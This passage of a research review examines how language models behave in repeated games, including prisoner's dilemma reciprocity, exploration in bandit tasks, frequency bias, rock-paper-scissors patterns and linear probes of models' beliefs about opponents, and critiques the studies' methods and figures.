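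- Strict reciprocators cooperate in more than 60 per cent of cases after cooperation and in less than 10 per cent after defection.
- Grudge-holders also cooperate in more than 60 per cent of cases after cooperation, but in less than 3 per cent after defection.
- Unconditional defectors stay below 20 per cent after cooperation and below 10 per cent after defection.
- Anti-reciprocators cooperate more often after defection than after cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one.

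A supplement adds the categories of moderate and weak reciprocators for the models in between. The table below shows eight of the 25 models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's cooperation rate across games, in percentage points.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation (%) | Cooperated after defection (%) | Cooperated overall (%) | Spread | Spread if unconditional | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
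| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 71.5 | 33.6 | 14.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 15.8 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 15.7 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 50.3 | 34.0 | 15.8 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 7.7 | Unconditional defector |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | Unconditional defector |
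| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 12.6 | Anti-reciprocator |

The column "spread if unconditional" does not come from Affonso. It gives the spread to expect from a model that cooperates with the same probability p in every round, whatever happens. Over ten rounds, that is

√(p(1 − p) / 10)

This is approximate, because some of the games have more than ten rounds or more than two choices, but the differences are large. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated often in some games and rarely in others, and its spread is more than twice what an unconditional strategy would produce. GPT-5 Nano's spread of 4.2 is close to the 3.8 expected from a model that cooperates at random in 1.5 per cent of rounds. This spread and its two conditional rates make GPT-5 Nano the clearest case among Affonso's 25 models of a model that plays the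 same way against everyone.

GPT-5 Mini fits the label less well because it cooperated almost four times as often after its opponent cooperated (10.5 per cent) as after its opponent defected (2.8 per cent). It still meets Affonso's definition, which requires only that both rates be low. The difference may not be a response to the opponent's moves, since both players may simply have become less cooperative as the games went on.

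The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is also doubtful. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after a defection and differ only once the opponent cooperates again, so a cooperation rate near zero after a defection does not identify a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1, which cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time after a defection, also meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

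Some of these distinctions rest on very few moves. Affonso tested sixteen mostly cheaper models against each other, themselves and scripts, with five games for each combination. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against scripts, with one game for each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 counts as a strict reciprocator because it cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections, while Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder because it cooperated after about 5 of 181. Rounds in the same game are also not independent, since one early defection against grim trigger makes the script defect in every later round. The 88-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6's two rates is far too large for chance to explain, but one game isn't enough to show whether the model would respond to the same script the same way again.

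Affonso's main result is that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. Part of this gap comes from the opponents, which cooperated in about 72 per cent of rounds against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 31 per cent against GPT-5 Nano, partly because they were retaliating and partly because the two models faced different opponents. If Claude Opus 4.6 had kept the same two conditional rates of cooperation but its opponents had cooperated in only 31 per cent of rounds, it would have cooperated about 38 per cent of the time. The conditional rates are therefore a better guide to how a model responds than its overall cooperation rate.

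### Changes between model versions

Models with similar names can differ greatly in how much they respond. The gap in this table is the rate of cooperation after cooperation minus the rate after defection, from Affonso's data:

| Product line | Version | Cooperated overall (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 7.7 |
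| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 70.7 |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 32.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 42.9 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.3 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 74.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.4 |

Successive models show no general trend towards or away from fixed play. OpenAI's small models became much less responsive with GPT-5, while Google's Flash models went from almost no response to a very strong one. GPT-5.4 recovered most of what GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Less cooperation doesn't necessarily mean less responsiveness. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini but distinguished more sharply between cooperation and defection.

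By Affonso's figures, GPT-4o Mini defected in 49.7 per cent of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 93.7 per cent, which is less than twice as often. His warning that a company replacing the first with the second would get a model "that defects 33 times more frequently" is therefore overstated. The number 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. A company that relied on its agent to reward cooperative suppliers would still notice the switch to GPT-5 Mini.

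Affonso attributes these differences to how each developer trains its models, because models from the same company often resemble each other more than models of the same size. All six Anthropic models he tested responded strongly to their opponents, with gaps between 63 and 88 points. But he compared finished models without varying their training, so he could not identify which part of the training was responsible. A result for one version is also weak evidence about related models. GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to anything, although the full-size GPT-5 adjusted to payoffs in Pal and colleagues' tests. The newest models in Affonso's study are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show how their successors play.

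### Ignoring how long the game will last

A model can respond to its opponent and still ignore the conditions of the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. They stated this chance in the prompt and told the models to maximise their total score. The two main models cooperated in the following shares of their moves:

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
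|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| 25% | 87.1 | 76.8 |
| 75% | 95.7 | 2.2 |

With the usual payoffs, steady cooperation with a grim trigger player earns at least as many points as defecting only if the chance of another round is at least one half. That chance was 90 per cent in the longest games, 75 per cent in the middle condition and 25 per cent in the shortest games. A player who wants the most points should therefore stop cooperating only in the shortest games. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost completely stopped cooperating in those games, whereas GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before.

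GPT-4o mini reacted to defection even in the shortest games, so its play there was not unconditional in the sense used here, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call it "pure, unconditional cooperation". After a round in which it had cooperated and the opponent had defected, it cooperated only 16.7 per cent of the time. This figure seems to rest on just six decisions, because Payne and Alloui-Cros count five retaliations, but the rates in the longer games were similar, at 15.5 and 18.5 per cent. GPT-4o mini was following much the same reactive rule in all three conditions. It rarely had a chance to retaliate in the shortest games because most of them ended after one round.

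Only Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to an unconditional strategy. In the shortest games it defected after every possible outcome, and its few cooperative moves all came in opening rounds. It adapted to the conditions by playing the same way against every opponent. The other model failed to adapt to the conditions, though it still responded to its opponents.

GPT-4o mini did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the shortest games when measured by survival, but only slightly worse when measured by average score. Each tournament began with two copies of each of twelve players, ten scripts and two models. After each of the five phases, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. In the shortest games, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen. Yet GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17 points per move, close to Gemini's 2.21.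 GPT-4o mini's average covers only the first two phases, when many cooperative players remained. Gemini's also covers the later phases, in which it mostly met other defectors and earned 1 point per move.

The models' written explanations may help explain the difference. In a coded sample from the shortest games, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini cited the 75 per cent chance that the game would end and then cooperated to build trust. Gemini mentioned the length and still cooperated in only one explanation in the sample, where it wrongly gave the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning affected the choice. However, they ran each tournament only once, and ten explanations are too few to characterise GPT-4o mini.

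GPT-4o mini's reactive rule was not entirely fixed. In another tournament, it cooperated 47.3 per cent of the time after an opponent exploited it, about three times as often as against the scripts. Most of its opponents in that tournament were language models or a program that tried to infer its strategy, and each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. The model may have taken earlier rounds into account, since the prompt included up to twenty of them.

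Affonso found a related difference in games with a known end. He told the models there would be ten rounds, so they could defect in the last one without risking punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 per cent in round 9 and 56.9 per cent in round 10. The approaching end made no visible difference to it, although it was among the models most responsive to the opponent's last move. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that it did not reason backwards from the last round. The sample prompt he prints does not tell the model to maximise its points, as GPT-4o mini's instructions explicitly did, so cooperating in the last round may not be a mistake.

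### Conflicting results for Llama 3.3 70B

Llama 3.3 70B was one of the most cooperative models in one study and one of the least cooperative in another. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, it gave 18.71 of its 20 tokens on average. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in 19.9 per cent of rounds, and less often after cooperation than after defection.

The experiments differed in several ways. In the public goods game, Llama probably played in groups of its own copies, which raised their contributions together and could reward each other. The prompt also referred to contributing to a project. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, Llama's opponents included defectors, and it had to choose between two arbitrary letters whose meanings could change from one round to the next. A model that contributes readily when a prompt uses cooperative language, but loses track of what neutral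 letters mean, would produce both results. Affonso's data contain a similar contrast. Llama scored 0.59 on his index of trust, slightly above the 0.57 average for Anthropic's models. The index is based on how much a player entrusts to a partner in another set of games. His published tables combine the ten cooperation games, so it's unclear from them whether Llama was also generous in his public goods games.

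Llama contributed heavily, but its contributions barely changed with the payoffs tested. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.2 or 2.5, its average contribution stayed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens. In a group of seven, a player loses 0.83 tokens for each token contributed at a multiplier of 1.2, and 0.64 at 2.5. At both multipliers, giving nothing is still best for the individual and giving everything is best for the group, so an agent had no compelling reason to change. But Llama's steady giving across payoffs resembles o3-mini's steady giving over time, and only o3-mini's was labelled "rigid". Each of the changed conditions was run only once.

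Llama's low cooperation in Affonso's games also has more than one explanation. Affonso writes that Llama's pattern rewards opponents for defecting and matches no known heuristic, but one of his own scripts, reverse tit-for-tat, behaves the same way. Win-stay lose-shift can look similar in a player that defects most of the time, because it keeps defecting against a cooperator and switches to cooperation after mutual defection. A weak tendency to follow win-stay lose-shift would make Llama cooperate more after defection, in response to its own payoffs.

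A fixed schedule could have the same effect. Suppose an agent cooperates only in rounds 5 and 10, and its opponent plays tit-for-tat. The opponent cooperates in rounds 1 and 6, and the agent defects in the round after each. The opponent defects seven times before the last round, and the agent cooperates after two of those defections. The agent's cooperation rate is therefore 0 per cent after the opponent cooperates and 29 per cent after it defects, although the agent ignores the opponent completely. Llama's results suggest a similar pattern. Its cooperation rate varied by 9.9 points between games, less than the 12.6 expected if it had cooperated at random in a fifth of rounds. It seems to have cooperated about twice in most games, largely regardless of the opponent. Separate rates for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round would help to decide between these explanations,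 but Affonso reports only two rates per model.

### Individual agents in a large network

Individual players can respond strongly even when behaviour across the group is flat or similar. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine openly available models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In each round, every player either cooperated with all of its neighbours or defected against all of them. A player earned 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 from each cooperating neighbour if it defected, and nothing from a neighbour who defected. The models saw only the previous round. They were prompted to maximise their earnings and told that their neighbours were human.

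Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4, which came closest to the human data, for their detailed comparison. On a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, people cooperated in 36.8 per cent of rounds on average and Llama 4 agents in 29.1 per cent. In both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points compared with 6.9 for the agents.

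The agents' choices depended on their neighbours, often more strongly than people's did, even though the agents were similar enough to be mistaken for players with a fixed rate of cooperation. On the grid, the effect was sometimes the opposite of the human one. People who had defected were more likely to return to cooperation if more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas Llama 4 agents that had defected were less likely to. One possible reason is that a defector earned 10 from every cooperating neighbour, and so did best when many of them cooperated. If so, this was again a form of win-stay lose-shift.

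The agents also differed more from one another when their surroundings varied more. In a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the standard deviation among Llama 4 agents was 14.8 points, close to the human 15.8. The agents' standard deviation fell to 8.9 points when the software reshuffled the connections after every round but kept each agent's number of neighbours the same. All the agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, so much of the variation probably came from their particular neighbours.

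## Too little experimenting and too much repetition

An agent can learn only from the outcomes it sees. If it stops trying an action, it can't learn that the action has become worthwhile. It may then play like an agent with an unconditional strategy, even if it tracks its earnings closely.

Suppose the opponent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma defects in round 1 and plays tit-for-tat from then on. The agent cooperates in round 1, earns 0, and defects in every later round. In round 2 the opponent copies the agent's cooperation from round 1, so the agent earns 5. From round 3 both players defect and the agent earns 1 per round, for a total of 0 + 5 + 8 = 13. If the agent had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 0 + 9 × 3 = 27.

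The agent's own results made its mistake look reasonable. Cooperation earned 0 points in its only trial, while defection averaged 13 / 9 = 1.44. Yet even as late as round 9, returning to cooperation would have earned more, with 0 points in that round and 3 in the last, compared with a total of 2 for defecting in both. The agent would have had to cooperate at least twice in a row to discover this, because cooperating lowers its score at first and raises it only in the next round.

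### The bandit task

Researchers isolate this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a task named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a random payoff whose average is fixed but unknown to the player. The player sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so it has to divide its rounds between exploring (trying options to learn their average payoffs) and exploiting (choosing the option that looks best).

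The options don't react to the player's choices, so external regret and policy regret are the same. If a model gets stuck on one option, the cause can't be a wrong belief about an opponent or a preference for fairness.

The greedy algorithm tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far. Suppose one option gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better option gives 0 on its first trial and the worse one gives 1. The worse option's average can then fall but never reach 0, so the algorithm never tries the better option again.

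A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward. In a simple version, the bonus is √(1/n) for an option tried n times. An option that averaged 0.6 over sixteen trials scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, while one that returned 0.3 on its only trial scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so UCB tries the second option again.

### What the 2024 studies found

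*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. The best button gave one point 60 per cent of the time, and the others did so 40 per cent of the time. The basic prompt listed every past choice and reward and asked for an answer without reasoning. With this prompt, in more than 60 per cent of 500-round runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it.

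In shorter runs, scores alone would have hidden this problem. After 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median score of 0.63 on a rescaled measure of reward, compared with 0.55 for UCB. Yet GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half of five of its ten runs, while UCB failed to do so in only 2 per cent of its runs. In some of its other runs, GPT-4 had settled on the best button by luck.

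Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when its prompt included a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payoff, and an instruction to reason step by step. Some other prompts, which asked for a probability for each button, led GPT-4 to explore too much. It kept choosing all five buttons about equally often and made little use of the information it gathered.

Models also misjudged outcomes that they did see. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) mostly presented options in fixed pairs and showed four models the payoff of each option, chosen or not. It then offered the same options in new pairs. Suppose an option worth $20 first appears beside one worth $15, and an option worth $30 beside one worth $35. A model that remembers only which option was better in each pair will choose the $20 option over the $30 one.

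In one of the five tasks, an ideal player would have picked the option that had looked better in its original pair 62.5 per cent of the time. The models did so 72.1 per cent of the time, and 92.6 per cent when the prompt spelled out the comparisons. Hayes and colleagues did not test games, but a similar bias could do harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection beats cooperation in every direct comparison even when steady cooperation earns more over time.

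### Greedy choices and frequency bias

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, explore poorly. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds. With ten options and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent. The models rarely tried anything new after the first ten rounds and mostly chose the best of the few options they knew.

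With twenty options, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent of them. This is not necessarily a mistake, because trying every option once would take 20 of the game's 50 rounds. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB in this condition, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short game.

Their second test concerned frequency bias, the tendency to choose the action that appears most often in the history, regardless of what it earned. They wrote histories of random choices among ten options, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times, and asked the models for the next move. The smallest model chose the most frequent option 96 per cent of the time, and the largest 14 per cent. The largest model mostly avoided this bias but still chose greedily.

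In the third test, the largest model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each option's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the option with the highest score in 87 per cent of cases, but in those cases it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time. It chose the best option among those it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). By the definitions used, these two choices can differ only while some option remains untried. The model had therefore correctly calculated that it should try a new option, but chose one it had already tried. A similar gap between belief and action occurs in games.

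When the software made the models try every option at the start, the largest model performed nearly as well as UCB, so its main weakness, at least in these small tasks, was gathering information. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) also found that models exploit well in small tasks but do worse in moderately large ones.

### Why a model might copy the most frequent action

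A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Text is repetitive, so if a list contains "Action=green" forty times, the most likely next entry is "Action=green". The payoffs beside the entries affect the prediction only if payoffs in the training text affected what came next.

Competent people tend to repeat what works, so the most common action in records of their decisions is often a good one. A model trained to imitate such records can do well by copying that action without learning why it was common. This shortcut fails when the history comes from a random player, as in the test of Gemma 2, or from the model's own early mistakes.

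Schmied and colleagues attribute the "copycat" bias to training by imitation, noting that researchers have found the same bias in other systems trained this way. Their finding that training on rewards weakened the bias fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The largest Gemma 2 model also learned from text but showed little of the bias, so such training doesn't make it inevitable.

In a repeated game, frequency bias would reinforce itself, because each copied move makes that action more common in the history. An agent that defected in most of the early rounds would keep defecting, and its moves would look the same as those of an agent that always defects.

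Frequency bias could also look like reciprocity. The history usually includes the opponent's moves, so "defect" appears more often in the prompt when the opponent defects more. A model that copied the most common word would defect more against defectors and cooperate more with cooperators. An experimenter could rule this out by giving the two players different labels for the same actions.

### Newer models

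More recent models still explore too little in some tasks. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. One task was to find the highest point of a curve with many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, the models explored a tree in which some branches paid well at first and then levelled off, while others started low but rose steadily. Returning to cooperation with a tit-for-tat player pays off late in the same way. The table gives the best value found as a share of the maximum:

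| | Curve, 36 queries | Tree, 36 queries | Tree, 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Simple search program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The search programs are only a few lines long. The one for the curve uses 80 per cent of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found. Reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse at both tasks, though the comparison doesn't include the full-size GPT-5 in reasoning mode. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting can't help an ideal searcher in these tasks. The improvement suggests that single runs often got stuck.

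*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from reasoning in a task that separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. Players tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without earning anything, and then had to name the biased one. A red result on the first test of button A raises the probability that A is the biased button from 25 to 37.5 per cent, and a green result lowers it to about 6 per cent.

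Eight models played both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced the success lost through poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss through poor choice of tests by only 3.0 points. With reasoning, the models lost an average of 2.9 points through poor use of evidence and 5.1 through poor choice of tests. People lost more through poor use of evidence (5.8 points) than through poor choice of tests (1.5 points).

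The best policy in this task is to keep testing whichever available button is most likely to be biased, so the models' weakness was not a refusal to try alternatives. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its tests almost independently of the evidence. Models with extended reasoning were also less prone to repeating their last choice out of habit.

The names of the options can stop a model from exploring at all. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. When the option called "Highest" gave the fewest points, Qwen's regret rose to between 71 and 90 per cent of the maximum, depending on the story in the prompt. In a clothing recommendation task, OLMo 3.1 chose the worst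 option every time, so its regret was 100 per cent of the maximum.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB in most conditions, but its regret rose to 56 per cent in the clothing task when the names suggested the wrong choice. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but many of the differences are very large. These results support using neutral letters in the prisoner's dilemma, where words such as "cooperate" and "defect" have their own associations.

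The models also explored more when all payoffs were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the options were the same. The usual payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are never negative, so a model stuck in mutual defection at 1 point per round may rarely try something else. Subtracting 2 from every payoff would test whether a negative payoff makes the model experiment, without changing the best choice in a game of fixed length.

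### Predictable play in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who repeats a pattern loses to an opponent who notices it. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models play 24-round games against scripted opponents and copies of themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Against a script that repeated a cycle of moves, the newer Claude models won the most points, and Mistral Large often adapted late or inconsistently.

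When models played each other, most chose the three actions about equally often and scored close to zero. But equal shares do not prove that play was unpredictable, because a player who repeats the sequence rock, paper, scissors eight times also uses each action a third of the time.

Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. The unexploitable strategy is then to play scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each. Many models instead played all three moves about equally often. Always playing paper against an opponent who plays equal shares earns an average of (3 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0.67 points per round, so if two such models met, either could gain by switching to paper. They could have worked this out from the payoffs in the prompt, without experimenting.

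Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested for predictable sequences. They had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, play one another for 50 rounds and checked whether each player's next move depended on whether it had just won, lost or tied. It did in 63 of 126 model records and 36 of 90 human records. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce this result in about six of the 126 model records.

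They then used two scripts to see whether players could adapt. In the names of the scripts, "upgrade" means switching to the action that beats one's last move (from rock to paper), and "downgrade" means switching to the action that loses to it (from rock to scissors). The figures are average wins minus losses:

| Script | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-upgrade | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| Win-downgrade, lose-stay | +6.42 | −6.44 |

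The two scripts require different replies. Suppose the script plays rock and loses to paper. The first script switches to paper, so the player should switch to scissors. The second stays with rock, so the player should stay with paper. If the script's rock instead beats the player's scissors, the first script repeats rock and the second switches to scissors. The results of two fixed rules in the round after a win or loss are:

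| Player's rule | Against win-stay, lose-upgrade | Against win-downgrade, lose-stay |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade after a win, downgrade after a loss | Wins | Loses |
| Stay after a win, upgrade after a loss | Ties | Wins |

The models' results fit the first rule, with wins against one script and losses against the other. DeepSeek R1 is the clearest example, scoring +7.00 against the first script and −20.33 against the second. It may have kept playing as if its opponent had a common human habit, even while it was losing. The other five models averaged −3.67 against the second script.

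The human results fit the second rule. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) notes that people often play roughly this way, moving to the next action in the order rock, paper, scissors after a loss. It also traces win-stay lose-shift to an early algorithm for bandit problems. People may have beaten the second script through habit, without working out its rule. Average scores can't show which rules the players followed, and they can't show that people adapted better.

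Later models did much better in Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played 300-round games against fifteen scripts that 411 people had also faced. Some scripts followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, and others looked for patterns in the player's moves. The strongest models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled the opponent in more detail than the program for people did, and it took into account what the other moves would have earned.

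These wins are compatible with poor exploration in bandits. A rock-paper-scissors player sees the opponent's move and can calculate what all three actions would have scored that round, whereas a bandit player must try an option to learn its reward.

### Back to the prisoner's dilemma

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can also calculate what the other action would have earned in the same round, but it has to try cooperating to see whether the opponent will return it. The scripts that Georgousis and colleagues used can't show whether models try this. Their version of tit-for-tat picks the best reply to the other player's last move, which is always to defect. Two of the other three scripts also always defect, and the third follows a fixed cycle of cooperation and defection. An agent that always defects therefore gets the highest possible score against all four.

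Their measure of "opponent comprehension" has the same weakness. It is the round from which a player earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. A player who always defects never earns less than its opponent, so it gets a perfect score from round 1, before it has seen any of its opponent's moves.

The games between copies of the same model are more informative. Mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points per round and mutual defection gave 2, over sixteen rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B consistently scored 64, the total for cooperating in every round, although Llama had rarely cooperated in Affonso's games. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged between 31.4 and 49.4 points, depending on the prompt and on whether Claude used its reasoning mode. If both copies had defected in every round, each would have scored 32.

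In some of these conditions the models cooperated in at most a tenth of rounds, or one or two attempts per game. A model lost 1 point by cooperating with a defecting partner, and would have gained 2 from each later round of mutual cooperation. A partner that also defected by default might not have responded to just one attempt, so each copy would probably have had to cooperate several times to find out whether the other would reciprocate.

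## From observing the opponent to acting on it

An agent can see enough of its opponent's moves and still respond badly. In each round it has to read the history, estimate what the opponent will do, work out which action earns most against that estimate, and choose that action. A mistake at any step can keep it playing the same way round after round, and an observer may not be able to tell from its moves alone which step went wrong.

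### One round, step by step

Suppose an agent plays a repeated game with two actions, A and B. It earns 2 points if both players choose A, 3 points if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The opponent is one of two types. In every round, type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.4. At first, the agent thinks both types are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

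The opponent then plays A, A and B. Bayes' theorem says how each move should change the odds of type 1 against type 2:

new odds = old odds × P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2)

Each A doubles the odds of type 1, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Each B divides them by three, because 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. After A, A and B the odds are 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, or 4 to 3, so the probability of type 1 is 4/7.

The chance that the opponent plays A next is therefore 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.4 = 0.63. Choosing A earns an average of 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 points and choosing B earns 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, so the best response is A. If the opponent plays B once more, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the chance of A falls to 0.52. B then earns an average of 1.43 points and A earns 1.05, so the agent should switch to B.

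An agent that overlooked the second move would put the odds at 2 to 3 and choose B too early. An agent that calculated correctly but had a habit of answering "A" would not switch to B. Over a few rounds, its moves would look like those of an agent with an unconditional strategy.

This opponent ignores the agent's moves, so the action that earns the most in the next round is also the best in the long run. Against tit-for-tat, the agent would also have to work out how its choice affects later rounds.

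### Reading a belief from inside a model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured these steps separately. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, whose public weights let researchers inspect what happens inside them. In the repeated games, the opponent played A with a fixed probability, and the software drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10. The prompt contained the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history and asked for a single letter. The software also generated the model's past moves at random, so failure to explore could not affect the evidence the model received.

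As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, researchers run the model on many games in which they know the opponent's true probabilities, and adjust the weights until the formula's output is as close as possible to those probabilities. They then test the formula on new games. Sobotka and colleagues collected 4,000 repeated games and kept a fifth of them for testing.

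They call the probe's output the model's internal belief, meaning the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract just before the model chooses. The estimate counts as a belief under this definition whether or not the model uses it.

Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models directly what they thought. The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four of five comparisons: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a game, another player's card in a simple form of poker, and the identity of the odd one out in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The models' statements were more accurate only about the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe.

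The comparison was uneven because the probe for the repeated games had learned from 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had to answer immediately, without such training or written reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, described their opponents much more accurately.

A probe might also do the calculation itself instead of finding a result that the model had already worked out. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the moves and payoffs. The formula did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type. The probes beat chance at both, so the model must have done part of that work. But the formula came close to the probe at estimating the opponent's probability of playing A, which is roughly the share of A's in the history and needs only a simple count.

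Models had more trouble when they had to combine several steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by their probabilities, as in the example above, probes of the larger models identified the right one more than 75 per cent of the time. When each type used different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, so the model had to work out how such an opponent would play, and accuracy was sometimes close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

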